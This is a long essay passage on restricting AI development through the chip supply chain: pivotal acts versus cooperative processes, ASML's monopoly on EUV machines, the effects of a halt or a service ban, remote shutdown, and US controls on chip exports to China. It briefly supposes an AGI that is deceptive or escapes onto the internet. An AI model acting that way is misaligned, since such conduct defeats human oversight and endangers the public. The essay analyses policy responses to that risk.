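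His other argument is that planning a pivotal act does harm even if nobody carries it out. An organization with such a plan has to hire people willing to be hostile toward the rest of the world. Other institutions will not want to work with it, and as it grows, its staff will start to suspect one another of disloyalty. If it obtains a powerful technology, the organization will feel pressure to use it before rivals can defend themselves. Those rivals, fearing for their property and physical safety, will race harder and take more risks. The head of a technology company might also wonder whether employees who would attack a competitor for the greater good would do the same to their employer.

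Critch supports these predictions with reasoning about people's incentives rather than with cases. They seem plausible for companies, and they fit states as well. If other governments learned that the United States planned to destroy foreign fabs, they would have good reason to build more fabs, spread them out and protect them. This would weaken the concentration that had made the plan feasible. An AGI company's secret plan also carries the risk that the AGI itself is deceptive, which a government using ordinary means would not face.

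Critch would accept some uses of force. He thinks humanity should develop ways to disable hardware quickly in an emergency, for example if an AGI escapes onto the internet or a country develops one irresponsibly, but he objects to AGI companies planning this. By "forcibly" he means using methods that violate, or threaten to violate, private property or norms of public communication. Bombing a fab abroad would clearly be forcible in this sense, but a government closing a domestic fab under a properly passed law arguably would not be.

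The second post, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), distinguishes an outcome from the process people use to reach it. Critch imagines an "AI immune system" with a much more secure internet and a network of devices that shut down any equipment that appears to be running a rogue AI. He would prefer that several states and companies each build and install parts of this system, rather than one institution imposing it on everyone.

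Critch argues that the process is safer because it can happen piece by piece and does not change the whole world at once. He grants that an outcome is usually harder to reach when many actors have to cooperate, but thinks this case is an exception because a process does not constantly alarm everyone else or require staffing a laboratory with people who think like villains. He does not predict that humanity will succeed.

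Others thought Critch had underestimated the difficulty of coordinating the world. One commenter on the first post argued that a unilateral act would be far easier, even with all the drawbacks Critch had listed. Timing is also a problem, because people who try cooperation first and keep force in reserve may not know that cooperation has failed until somebody has built AGI.

Yudkowsky replied to the second post that Critch's example sounded milder than his own only because it was vague. He asked who would run the shutdown devices, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what violence they would use against countries that refused. He had chosen the phrase "burn all GPUs" to be frank about how frightening such measures are. Another commenter asked what would happen if the devices were in the United States and the suspected AI was in China or Russia. Using them would be an attack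 on another country unless that country had already agreed.

### Why both approaches lead to the same factories

A process aimed at fabs is much less vague than an AI immune system, because inspectors would check what known factories are producing instead of monitoring every computer or trying to recognize a rogue AI by its behavior. It also requires less coordination than most global policies, since only a few governments have jurisdiction over the essential companies. This weakens the claim that acting alone must be easier.

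The same facts would help someone planning a pivotal act. Because there are few sites, there are few places to attack or parties to persuade. Fabs are also too large to hide from attackers or inspectors. Replacements take years, so an attack would have a lasting effect, and treaty members would have time to respond if they saw someone building a new plant.

Concentration does not help both equally, however. In a negotiation, each essential country can refuse, and the fewer substitutes it has, the more it can demand in return. Negotiation also usually leaves the factories standing, so governments can change their minds later. This makes them more willing to agree, but it also makes the arrangement easier to abandon.

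*Bring "Ban faster SIMD semiconductors" into the Overton window*, a short forum post, recommends talking about a ban until it enters the Overton window, the range of policies the public considers acceptable, so that regulators who decide that "something must be done" about AI will have it ready. Yudkowsky wrote that all known pivotal acts lie outside the window and that he expects them to stay there.

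A SIMD ("single instruction, multiple data") processor applies one instruction to many pieces of data at once, which suits the enormous numbers of identical calculations in a neural network. GPUs largely work this way. Like Berglas, the post compares chips with nuclear fuel, calling them the enriched uranium of AI. It notes that research took less than 10 percent of the Manhattan Project's budget, whereas the effort to make the uranium and plutonium was about as large as the car industry of the time.

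The post applies the same reasoning to people. Even if a government persuaded 99 percent of physicists or AI researchers to do nothing dangerous, the remaining 1 percent might still be enough to do the dangerous work. A factory, by contrast, needs thousands of people in many industries, and the chip supply chain needs hundreds of thousands. Governments can seize the assets of those who break the rules. The proposal applies ordinary law to the supply chain and requires no attacks.

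Banning only SIMD chips is meant to limit opposition from other industries, since the post says these chips have few major uses besides AI, video games and cryptocurrency mining. Advanced fabs mostly make non-AI chips, so a narrow ban could spare most of the industry. But the category is broader than the post implies. Nearly every phone and laptop contains a small GPU, and ordinary CPUs have SIMD instructions too. A workable law would need a performance limit, and designers would build chips just below it.

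Because the proposal applies only to faster chips, developers could still buy more chips of the permitted speed. It is therefore closer to Gwern's plan to slow Moore's law than to closing fabs, and on its own it would probably delay AGI less than closing fabs would.

Yudkowsky later argued for law in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026), which calls for a treaty that would put the specialized chips used for large AIs in a limited number of data centers and allow their use only under international supervision. He still describes this as force, but says it should be "predictable, predicted, avoidable, and avoided." Countries would know the rules in advance, and the signatories would attack an unsupervised data center with conventional weapons only after diplomacy had failed.

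He also explains why violence by individuals, besides being wrong, would achieve nothing. If one AI company disappeared, others would buy the chips it would have used, and Nvidia would still sell everything it could make. If the head of Google DeepMind tried to shut the company down, its owners would appoint somebody else. A ban in a single country would also fail, since a superintelligence built in Iceland would be as dangerous as one built in California.

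Yudkowsky and Critch still disagree about the value of partial progress. Critch values a process partly because it can advance in pieces, while Yudkowsky thinks that stopping 5 percent of AI research would save nobody and only slightly postpone the end. The effect of closing only some fabs lies somewhere between these views. It would reduce the number of chips in the world, but the richest AI developers could outbid other customers for those that remain. An early agreement among a few governments would do little to restrain the leading developers until the other major chipmaking countries joined, but it could still be valuable as a step toward a larger agreement.

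## Stopping the production of EUV machines

There are few fabs, and only one company, ASML, can supply them with EUV machines. In *At last, an AI existential risk policy idea*, the policy columnist Yglesias (2022) presents ASML as the answer to an enforcement problem. The founders of several AI labs say their work could cause human extinction, yet the labs skip basic precautions such as air-gapping (keeping a computer physically separate from the internet). Yglesias blames competition, since a lab that took precautions would fall behind those that didn't.

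Governments normally solve that kind of problem with regulation, but American rules would not bind Chinese companies. China also has its own chip designers and fabs, so losing Western and Taiwanese suppliers would hurt it without stopping it. Yglesias saw EUV as the exception because, he wrote, all fabs that make modern chips use it. Whoever could regulate ASML would therefore be able to constrain AI developers everywhere. This argument is weaker now that Chinese manufacturers have made AI chips using only DUV machines.

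In November 2025, a member of the forum LessWrong suggested that the European Union could block AI progress by halting exports of EUV machines and their optics, since ASML, which makes the machines, and Carl Zeiss SMT, which makes the optics, are both based there. The writer accepted that existing machines would keep running for a while, but was certain that they need at least some maintenance or parts from ASML, and concluded that a ban would "inevitably" halt AI chip production over time.

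### How the machines print a chip layer

A chip consists of many patterned layers. To make each layer, a fab deposits a film of material on a silicon wafer and adds a light-sensitive coating. A machine then projects a shrunken image of the original pattern, called a mask, onto the coating. The fab develops the coating, etches away the unwanted material and starts on the next layer. Turning a wafer into finished chips takes hundreds of steps and up to six months, according to the *Strategic report* in ASML's annual report for 2025.

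The smallest feature a machine can print follows from a formula called the Rayleigh criterion:

CD = k₁ × λ / NA

CD is the size of the feature, λ is the wavelength of the light, and NA (numerical aperture) measures how wide a cone of light the optics can gather and focus. k₁ covers everything else in the process that affects feature size. The best DUV machines use 193-nanometer light with an NA of 1.35, while EUV machines use 13.5-nanometer light with an NA of 0.33. If k₁ is 0.3 for both, the DUV machine can print features of about 43 nanometers in one exposure, and the EUV machine about 12 nanometers. ASML's newest "High-NA" EUV machines raise the NA to 0.55, which reduces the feature size to about 7 nanometers.

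EUV light is hard to make and handle. In ASML's machines, a powerful laser hits tens of thousands of droplets of molten tin every second, turning them into a plasma that gives off the light. Air and glass absorb EUV light, so the machine works in a vacuum and uses mirrors instead of lenses.

Chipmakers use EUV only for the most intricate layers of their most advanced chips. DUV machines print most of the layers even on those chips.

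### Why there is only one supplier

Yglesias cites a report that ASML spent $9 billion and 17 years developing EUV. ASML introduced its current line of EUV machines in 2013 and shipped the first one meant for high-volume production in 2018. Canon and Nikon of Japan, which still compete with ASML in DUV, never brought an EUV machine to market. In 2012, three of ASML's customers, Intel, Samsung and TSMC, bought shares in the company and agreed to pay for some of its research.

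The market for EUV machines is small for a product this hard to make. In 2025, ASML spent €4.7 billion on research and development and sold 48 EUV machines. A competitor would have to spend on a similar scale for years before its first sale, then persuade chipmakers to trust an unproven machine in a factory worth tens of billions of dollars.

ASML designs and assembles the machines but buys most of the parts from suppliers. The German company Carl Zeiss SMT makes the optics for both EUV and DUV machines, so a German ban on exporting them would also affect DUV production. Another German company, Trumpf, makes the laser that hits the tin to produce EUV light. The light source is made in San Diego by Cymer, which ASML bought in 2013. Germany and the United States can therefore each stop the production of EUV machines by withholding a part, and the Netherlands can do so by blocking exports of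 the finished machines.

### How many machines there are

ASML's *Financial performance*, another part of the 2025 annual report, gives sales of 44 EUV machines in 2024 and 48 in 2025, four of them High-NA. These are the machines ASML counted in its revenue. The number shipped can differ because ASML sometimes delivers a machine months before the customer formally accepts it.

In July 2026, ASML (2026) put its capacity for the year at around 65 EUV machines, not counting High-NA. It planned to increase capacity by 30 percent in 2027 and was looking into another 30 percent for 2028. Evertiq's *ASML expects demand to outstrip supply in 2027 and 2028* (2026) reports that by October, ASML expected demand to exceed even this expanded capacity, and some customers were already asking about orders for 2029 and 2030.

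| Year | EUV machines | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 44 | Sales, including 2 High-NA |
| 2025 | 48 | Sales, including 4 High-NA |
| 2026 | About 65 | Capacity, without High-NA |
| 2027 | About 85 | Planned capacity, without High-NA |
| 2028 | About 110 | Capacity under study in July 2026, without High-NA |

ASML makes about 65 EUV machines a year, but a common kind of mistake overstates its output fourfold. An engineer at a Samsung fab, writing on a forum about whether AGI could speed up chipmaking, gave the figure as about 65 a quarter in one passage and 65 a year in another. ASML sold 113 new lithography machines in the third quarter of 2026, but that total includes all types, not just EUV.

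The engineer's price of about $300 million per machine is closer. Quartr's *ASML (ASML) Q4 2025 earnings summary* puts ASML's 2025 EUV sales at €11.6 billion, or about €240 million for each of the 48 machines. That average includes the more expensive High-NA models but leaves out some of what customers paid, because ASML booked part of its EUV revenue as upgrades.

The number of machines in use matters more for a halt than the number sold each year. ASML sold roughly 300 EUV machines from 2018 through 2025. Most are probably still working, since about 95 percent of all the machines ASML has sold in the past 30 years are still in use.

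### What a halt would leave running

If ASML delivered 65 machines in 2026 and then stopped, the world would have about 365 EUV machines at the end of 2028, instead of the roughly 560 expected under ASML's July plans. That is about a third fewer, and the gap in printing capacity would be wider because new machines are faster than old ones. A halt would therefore prevent much of the chip industry's growth, but the 365 machines would keep printing, and chip production would stay near its record high.

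Chip output would also keep rising for most of a year after the halt. The Samsung engineer estimates that assembling an EUV machine takes four to five months, and that assembling it and setting it up in a fab takes seven to nine. A machine that left ASML on the last day before the halt would therefore need three or four months of installation, and its first wafers could take another six months to become finished chips.

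AI chip production could rise for longer than that. If fabs raised the largest AI chip designers' share of advanced processor production from 12 to 24 percent, the supply of AI processors would double without any new EUV machines. TSMC and its competitors would have good reason to do this because AI companies can pay far more for a wafer than phone makers can, so phone and laptop buyers might be the first to notice a halt.

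Memory and packaging would limit the shift, since AI already uses most of the world's HBM and CoWoS capacity. Both limits can ease, because memory makers can switch more of their ordinary production to HBM and companies can expand packaging without EUV machines.

Chipmakers could also save their EUV machines for the layers that need them most and print others with repeated DUV exposures. ASML expected to be able to make around 130 of its most advanced DUV machines in 2026, twice its EUV capacity, and a ban on EUV machines alone would not affect that production. A government that wanted to freeze advanced chipmaking would have to stop production of both types, and stopping ASML would not be enough, because Canon and Nikon also sell DUV machines from Japan.

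Stopping the production of EUV machines would therefore take longer to work than closing fabs, and would have a weaker effect. It would have the most effect if AGI needs several times more computing power than today's fabs could supply over many years, but very little if AGI arrives within two or three years, because most of the chips it would run on would come from machines ASML has already delivered.

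### Parts, service and remote shutdown

According to the forum proposal, a ban would eventually stop chip production altogether, but that depends on how well the installed machines would run without ASML. If the ban covered only new machines, ASML could keep servicing the old ones, and output might even grow. ASML's current standard EUV model can process 220 wafers an hour, 37 percent more than its predecessor, and ASML has upgraded machines already in customers' fabs to match that rate. Such upgrades give chipmakers another way to increase production (Nordqvist, 2026, *ASML weighs more capacity after a record €11.7 billion quarter*), although the rest of the factory has to keep pace.

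A broader order could also cut off upgrades, spare parts and engineers. Service and upgrades brought ASML €8.2 billion in 2025, a quarter of its revenue, and about €3.3 billion in the third quarter of 2026. These figures cover all of ASML's machines and include optional improvements, so they don't measure how much servicing an EUV machine needs to keep running. ASML stations support engineers near its customers, including in Arizona, where TSMC and Intel have fabs.

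Customers have some ability to maintain their machines without ASML. ASML lists as a business risk that they may do more of the servicing themselves or hire other companies to do it. They would still need parts, and ASML relies on single suppliers for some of the most important ones.

ASML introduced an older lithography machine, the PAS 5500, in the early 1990s, and nearly all of them are still in use. To keep them running until at least 2035, ASML has had to redesign electronic parts that nobody makes any more, recover lost documentation and reverse-engineer its own components, while the engineers who knew the machines best retire. Lithography machines can last for decades, but these have done so with ASML's help. EUV machines are much more complicated, and the oldest in high-volume production date only from 2018.

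The forum writer is probably right that chip production would decline if ASML withdrew all support, but nobody has shown how fast. A service ban would come close to shutting down the fabs if many machines failed in the first year. If they ran for five years with little loss, the ban would add almost nothing to a halt in EUV machine production during the period that most worries people who expect AGI soon.

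In May 2024, Bloomberg reported, citing unnamed sources, that ASML and TSMC could disable EUV machines remotely if China invaded Taiwan, and that ASML had reassured Dutch officials about this ability. If the report is accurate, a halt aimed at ASML could stop advanced production at once in every fab that uses EUV, rather than only as existing machines wear out.

The reported purpose of remote shutdown was to keep an invader from using captured machines, with the owner's cooperation. If the machines of TSMC, Samsung or Intel were disabled against their will, the companies and their governments would see it as an attack on their property, and ASML would be unlikely to sell any of them a machine again. A government could realistically use remote shutdown to enforce an agreement that the chipmaking countries had already accepted, for example against a fab that another country had seized. Using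 it to impose a halt on the chipmaking countries would have most of the drawbacks that Critch found in pivotal acts.

### How long a replacement would take

A halt lasts only until someone else can make EUV machines, and ASML's history suggests this would take a long time. ASML took 17 years to develop EUV, including about five between introducing its current line and shipping a machine for high-volume production. When it was already the only company that knew how to build EUV machines, it still took almost ten years to develop an improved version, High-NA.

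A newcomer would have some advantages that ASML lacked. It would know that EUV works and which approach succeeded, and it could hire people who had built the machines. It would also have eager customers. At the end of 2025, ASML had €38.8 billion in unfilled orders, about two thirds of that for EUV. If ASML stopped selling, those buyers would have a strong reason to fund a replacement.

How long it would take to replace ASML depends on which governments join the halt. If the Netherlands acted alone, Zeiss could still make mirrors and the San Diego plant could still make light sources. A successor would have to replace ASML's work of designing the machine, integrating its parts and writing its control software. That would be very hard, but much easier than starting from nothing. If Germany and the United States joined the halt, a newcomer would also have to reproduce the optics and the light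 source. If Anyone Builds It estimates that replicating the chip supply chain would take more than a decade. That seems reasonable for EUV if all three governments took part, but too long if the Netherlands acted alone and the other two opposed the halt.

AI might shorten the work. The Samsung engineer guessed that if AI could do all digital office work at ten times human speed, yearly growth in advanced chip production would rise only from 14 percent to between 16.8 and 18.2 percent over the next two or three years. Machines would still take months to assemble and test, and fabs would still have to run real wafers to find problems. This guess concerns the expansion of an existing industry. AI could make more difference to a newcomer, which would have more design problems to solve, but the newcomer would also have to build and test prototypes.

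Several startups are working on alternatives to ASML's EUV machines. Substrate, in San Francisco, announced in October 2025 that it had raised $100 million to develop lithography with X-rays, which have shorter wavelengths than EUV light. Substrate produces the X-rays with a particle accelerator and plans to make chips in its own fabs, starting in 2028. That would be very fast by ASML's standards. Printing fine lines in a laboratory is not enough, because a production machine also has to align dozens of layers almost perfectly, work nearly all the time and process many wafers an hour.

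xLight, in California, is also building an accelerator, but to make EUV light. In December 2025, the US Department of Commerce agreed in principle to invest up to $150 million in it. Its light source is meant to work with ASML's machines, so success would make those machines more productive without giving anyone a substitute for them. Canon has taken another approach and sells a machine that stamps patterns onto wafers like a seal in wax. It avoids the need for EUV light, but chipmakers have not adopted it for leading-edge processors.

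None of these companies could replace ASML soon. They and China's state program to build its own EUV machines matter more if a halt has to last ten or twenty years. ASML already warns investors about well-funded new competitors, some of them motivated by national self-sufficiency. The more openly governments discuss using ASML to stop AI, the more reason other countries will have to fund such projects.

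### Whether Europe could act alone

ASML already needs an export license for its EUV machines, so the Dutch government could block most sales by refusing licenses. The EU has less direct power than the forum proposal assumes. In November 2025 it added some Dutch controls on chipmaking machines to the list that applies in all member states, but national governments still issue the licenses. An export ban would not cover sales within the EU, such as those to Intel's fab in Ireland, which uses EUV.

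Withstanding the reaction would be much harder. The Netherlands has refused to let ASML sell EUV machines to China, but it did so under American pressure and with its main allies on the same side. To halt the growth of AI, it would also have to block sales to TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix, Micron and Intel. It would be acting against the United States, Taiwan and South Korea at once, and against ASML, which gets nearly half its revenue from new EUV machines.

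The United States could respond in many ways, such as imposing tariffs, restricting the export of AI chips to Europe or withholding cooperation on defense. Some members of Congress already want more control over ASML. The MATCH Act, a bill on export controls for chipmaking equipment, would try to bring ASML's shipments under American law even when they never pass through the United States, according to TechInsights' *The Chip Insider*. TechInsights describes ASML, the Dutch government and the EU as caught between China and the United States, and suggests that the bill may fail quietly.

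American control over the light source would not help much in such a dispute. Washington could use it to stop ASML from making EUV machines, which the Dutch would be doing anyway, but not to make ASML deliver them. Laws like the MATCH Act can likewise block sales but not compel them. The United States would have to rely on threats and on building a replacement. The Netherlands could hold out for as long as it was willing to bear the consequences, but Dutch voters would have to accept them for years, for a policy that left every existing AI chip and fab in operation. The Netherlands could legally halt production alone, but the halt would probably collapse within months.

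The United States could stop production even if the Dutch objected, by cutting off the light-source components that ASML makes in San Diego. If the American, Dutch and German governments acted together, there would be no other source of EUV machines. Such a decision would need far fewer governments than most global agreements. It would still have to withstand objections from Taiwan and South Korea, and American governments have so far wanted ASML to sell more machines to everyone except China.

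The three governments could also let ASML keep selling, but only to fabs that agreed to report who buys their AI chips or to admit inspectors. Chipmakers need new machines, upgrades and parts every year, and demand exceeds what ASML can make, so a fab that refused would fall behind its competitors. This would give the condition some force from the first year, whereas a complete halt would give up that influence as soon as it began. Yglesias saw a similar use for ASML, as a way "in" for regulation. The condition would not affect Chinese fabs that already do without EUV, and it would slow AI only if the governments also limited what the other fabs could make.

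## Export controls on China as a test of denial

The Netherlands has kept EUV machines, which only ASML makes, out of China since 2019, and the United States has restricted China's access to AI chips, high-bandwidth memory and many other chipmaking tools. No one else has used these chokepoints on such a scale, so the controls are the best evidence of how a large country copes when it loses access to advanced chips and the tools to make them.

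Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee in April 2026 that the United States was trying to keep American technology from helping China's military and to keep American AI models ahead. The controls never aimed to stop AGI, and American companies meanwhile built AI as fast as they could. Tang and Tran (2026) write in *A Changing Export Control Landscape* that Washington has not settled whether it wants to cap China's capability, slow its advance or merely influence the conditions in which it develops. If China lagged by a few months, the controls would have failed to cap its capability but might have succeeded in slowing its advance.

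### What the controls cover

The United States began pressing the Netherlands to block EUV sales in 2018, according to Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025). ASML told Reuters that it has never sold an EUV machine to a customer in China. The United States later widened the restrictions several times before relaxing one of them at the end of 2025.

| Date | Measure |
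|---|---|
| 2019 | The Netherlands withholds the license ASML needs to ship an EUV machine to China |
| 2020 | The United States stops TSMC from making chips for Huawei |
| October 2022 | The United States restricts exports to China of advanced AI chips and the tools for making them |
| 2023 | The Netherlands limits exports of some DUV machines, and in October the United States extends its rules to more chips and tools |
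| December 2024 | The United States bans sales of high-bandwidth memory to China |
| December 2025 | President Trump agrees to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to China in return for 25 percent of the revenue |
| January 2026 | The Commerce Department sets conditions for H200 sales |
| April 2026 | Members of Congress introduce the MATCH Act |
| December 2026 | A softened MATCH Act appears in the text of the annual defense bill |

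The H200 belongs to the generation before Blackwell, Nvidia's main line of AI chips in 2025. Tang and Tran report that it is about six times as powerful as the H20, previously the best Nvidia chip Chinese companies could legally buy. Under the January conditions, sellers must certify that their exports will not delay American orders or take factory capacity from American customers. Shipments to China may not exceed half of equivalent shipments to users in the United States. The chips must also pass through an American testing laboratory, which lets the government collect its 25 percent as a tariff.

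Some researchers estimated that these terms would let China buy nearly a million H200s, more than twice the number of comparable chips that its own fabs would make in 2026. The H200s would add about 6 percent to the AI compute in operation worldwide at the end of 2025. But the Chinese government limits these imports too. It has reportedly approved some purchases only if the buyer also bought Chinese chips, and has warned companies not to buy foreign chips unless they have to.

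Congress has pushed for tighter rules through the MATCH Act, which would give allies such as the Netherlands and Japan 150 days to match American restrictions on selling and servicing advanced chipmaking tools in China. If they refused, the Commerce Department itself would have to apply American controls to their equipment (Stanciuc, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*, 2026). The original bill covered immersion DUV machines, the most advanced DUV type, which print through a thin layer of water. It would have banned sales and servicing for five Chinese companies, including SMIC, Huawei and the memory maker ChangXin (CXMT) (Tom's Hardware, *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*, 2026).

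The Dutch foreign ministry called such reach beyond American borders "unacceptable between partners." The bill could put up to $9 billion of ASML's sales at risk, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reports that the Dutch trade minister was traveling to Washington in December to lobby against the bill, and that one Democratic senator thought it might be postponed until 2027.

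On December 8, however, a senior House Republican released a defense bill that includes the act, according to Shepardson and Freifeld's (2026) *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told them that this version is softer but would still ban the use of American technology in exports of several critical tools that China can now buy. He said the legislation would also ban Blackwell sales to China for 18 months and make the Commerce Department require licenses for remote access to AI chips. The House had not yet voted on the bill.

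### Advanced chips without EUV

SMIC makes 7-nanometer chips with DUV machines it bought from ASML. A single DUV exposure cannot print lines as close together as these chips require, so SMIC splits a layer's pattern across several masks. It prints and etches one set of lines, then prints the next set in the gaps. Each pass takes time on an expensive machine and must align with the previous one to within a few nanometers.

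Extra passes also create more chances for defects, which reduce the yield (the share of chips on a wafer that work). If each additional step spoiled 1 percent of the chips, 30 additional steps would leave about 74 percent working. A wafer costs the same to process however many of its chips work, so halving the yield doubles the cost of each working chip.

SMIC and Huawei don't publish their yields. In February 2024, the Financial Times reported that SMIC charged 40 to 50 percent more than TSMC for chips at 7 and 5 nanometers, and that its yield was less than a third of TSMC's. A year later, the newspaper reported that Huawei had raised the yield of its Ascend AI chips, which SMIC makes, from about 20 percent to nearly 40 percent. Both reports relied on unnamed sources, but they suggest that SMIC was improving at a process that remained expensive.

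Goujon and colleagues calculate how many Ascend chips China could make in 2027. With their most pessimistic yield and a quarter of its 7-nanometer capacity, China could make enough processors for about 1.2 million chips. With a 50 percent yield and half the capacity, it could make enough for more than 6 million. Doubling the capacity accounts for a factor of two in this roughly fivefold difference, so the pessimistic case implies a yield of about 20 percent. At a 40 percent yield, a quarter of the capacity would be enough for about 2.4 million chips.

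Nvidia shipped 6 million Blackwell chips in the four quarters through the third quarter of 2025. China's best case for 2027 would therefore match the number Nvidia had shipped about two years earlier, but with weaker chips. Chan reports smaller plans for 2026, when Huawei expected to make 750,000 of its latest Ascend chips and Cambricon, another Chinese designer, planned to deliver 500,000 AI chips. Huawei partly makes up for weaker chips by connecting hundreds of them into one system, which uses more electricity for the same work.

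Chinese designers supplied 41 percent of China's AI chip market in 2025, whereas Nvidia alone had at least 90 percent before 2023. Because the controls had removed Nvidia's best products from the market, this gain is weaker evidence of Chinese success than it would be under open competition. Still, Chinese designers now have customers who once had little reason to try their chips, and Chinese fabs aim to raise advanced chip production fivefold within a year or two.

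Those fabs may soon make more processors than China can pair with memory. Chinese designers have been drawing on limited stocks of foreign HBM since the ban. Goujon and colleagues expect memory shortages to keep output below even their optimistic forecast for processors. CXMT, the most likely Chinese supplier of HBM, was already shipping ordinary memory only two or three years behind the best. Its share of world capacity for ordinary memory had risen from 10 percent in 2024 to more than 16 percent.

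The AI boom outside China has helped CXMT. As SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron moved production to HBM, ordinary memory became scarce and expensive, which gave CXMT more money to expand. But CXMT depends heavily on foreign tools, so a ban on servicing them could hurt Chinese memory production as well as SMIC.

### Stockpiles, smuggling and rented chips

China bought a record $49.5 billion of chipmaking equipment in 2024, according to figures from the industry association SEMI reported by Tom's Hardware. Chinese customers accounted for 41 percent of ASML's machine sales that year, 33 percent in 2025 and about 20 percent in 2026. Some of this equipment went to fabs for ordinary chips, so the total overstates how much was bought to prepare for AI controls. But the restrictions arrived in stages, often after long public negotiations, which gave buyers good reason to order early.

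A ban on new sales leaves China's existing ASML machines in use, and they print every advanced chip the country makes. Goujon and colleagues expect that without foreign servicing and spare parts, these machines would degrade and eventually fail. Chinese fabs have been preparing for a loss of service. If the United States and its allies cut off service, it would be the first large test of how well a chip industry can run without ASML, and it would help estimate how long the world's EUV machines would last after a halt.

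Huawei also obtained processors made outside China. Gregory Allen (2025), in *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, reported that TSMC had made more than 2 million processors for Ascend chips, ordered by companies secretly acting for Huawei. Huawei's sales of Ascend chips are therefore not always evidence of what SMIC can produce.

Estimates of smuggling vary widely. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, 2025) estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. That many chips would be a large supply for one AI laboratory, but far fewer than the roughly one million H200s that China could legally buy under the January conditions.

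Chinese companies can also rent foreign chips in data centers abroad, so counting only the chips that enter China underestimates the compute available to Chinese developers. The US House has passed a bill to bring remote access under export control law, and the defense bill would do something similar. Tang and Tran warn that stricter rules on renting could increase demand for smuggled chips, while making chips easier to buy could reduce demand for renting.

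### China's own lithography machines

China has to replace ASML to make its supply chain independent. In July 2026, a source told Reuters that the state-owned Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology Group had started producing immersion DUV machines. It reportedly planned to make about five in 2026 and 20 in 2027 (Potkin, *Exclusive-China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools, source says*). ASML supplies about 130 a year.

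The news came a month after the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, predicted that China would not have such machines at commercial scale until the mid-2030s. Five machines that still need testing do not refute that forecast, although *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026) treats the first deliveries as an embarrassment for it. The machines also contain critical parts from Japan, and delays in getting those parts have limited production.

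An EUV machine is much harder to build. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a secret laboratory in Shenzhen had completed a prototype early that year. Former ASML engineers had built it by reverse-engineering the company's machines, using some components from older ASML machines. The prototype filled nearly a whole factory floor and produced EUV light, but had not made a working chip. The Chinese government wanted working chips from it by 2028, but people close to the project considered 2030 more realistic.

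ASML built its first working EUV prototype in 2001, and its customers first sold chips made with EUV in 2019. At that pace, a prototype from 2025 would lead to commercial chips in 2043. As a latecomer, China should be faster, but ASML could buy mirrors from Zeiss, while the Shenzhen team has struggled to obtain comparable ones. Even if the team made a few working chips by 2030, it would still be well short of a machine that a fab could run all day.

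In October 2026, the Shanghai startup Langdao Silex presented another EUV light source, with 90 percent of its components made in China. Li (2026) reports in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* that it produced only 15 watts and was three to five years from mass production. A group in Harbin has reached about 100 watts, while the sources in ASML's production machines deliver roughly 600. All else equal, a 15-watt source would take about 40 times as long as ASML's to expose a wafer.

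Experts interviewed for *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) doubted that China could develop a viable EUV machine within a decade. One, the materials scientist Ahn Jin-ho, thought the announcements might be partly meant to convince the United States that its restrictions were pointless. The official target is at least eight years earlier than the dates the experts considered plausible, and the evidence so far fits the later dates better, at least for volume production.

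### Strong models and foreign chips

Chinese AI models are much closer to the frontier than Chinese chips are. Sebastian Raschka calculates in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that the best Chinese open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models on December 3, 2026. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, while developers of closed models offer access only through their own services. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026.

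These figures may understate the gap. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions, but eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can tune a model to public tests, deliberately or not. Comparisons of public models also leave out the stronger models that the leading American companies have not released.

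Goujon and colleagues report that American AI companies spent five times as much on data centers as their Chinese counterparts in 2022 and 2023, and ten times as much in 2025. If compute alone determined progress, Chinese developers should have fallen more than ten months behind with so much less hardware.

Chan credits Chinese developers' ability to keep up partly to real innovations in efficiency, such as models that use only part of their network for each piece of text. Chinese developers also use distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The American companies' spending also covers serving customers and experiments that fail, so a tenfold difference in spending does not mean a tenfold difference in the compute used to train each model.

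Kimi's performance therefore cannot settle whether denial has failed. A benchmark score does not show whether a developer trained its model on Huawei chips in China, Nvidia chips bought before a ban, or rented machines in another country. If a company trains a model on rented Nvidia chips, its success shows that the controls left a gap, but not that a country could build the same model without foreign chips. Leading Chinese AI companies have also repeatedly called limited access to compute a core constraint on competing at the frontier.

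A better test would be a frontier model whose developer used only Chinese chips with Chinese memory for all its work, including research and producing training data. Even then, the chips would have been made with ASML machines unless China had replaced those too.

### Years gained and a second supply chain

People who know the Shenzhen project told Reuters that export restrictions had slowed China's progress toward self-sufficiency for years and limited Huawei's production of advanced chips. They are credible on this point because they work on or close to the effort to overcome the controls. The production figures support their account. With EUV machines, SMIC could probably have made better chips more cheaply, and without the limits on AI chips, Chinese companies could have bought far more from Nvidia.

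Other evidence suggests that the controls also strengthened the competitors they were supposed to hold back. Chinese toolmakers' share of equipment purchases by Chinese fabs rose from about 10 percent to 35 percent in three years, according to China's semiconductor industry association. Goujon and colleagues estimate the share at closer to a quarter. They also find that sales by China's five largest toolmakers grew at an average annual rate of 36 percent over seven quarters, while the leading foreign toolmakers' sales in China fell slightly. Since the end of 2025, China has required chipmakers to buy at least half the equipment for new fab capacity from domestic suppliers.

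China wanted to be self-sufficient in chips before the controls. In 2014, it already planned to lead every major part of the industry by 2030. Chinese companies had preferred foreign tools because those were better, but the controls forced them to help local suppliers improve. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, argues that further limits would only make Chinese competitors build their own tools faster. He has a financial interest in saying so, but Chan, who supports selective controls, also thinks they may speed up Chinese chip development in the long run.

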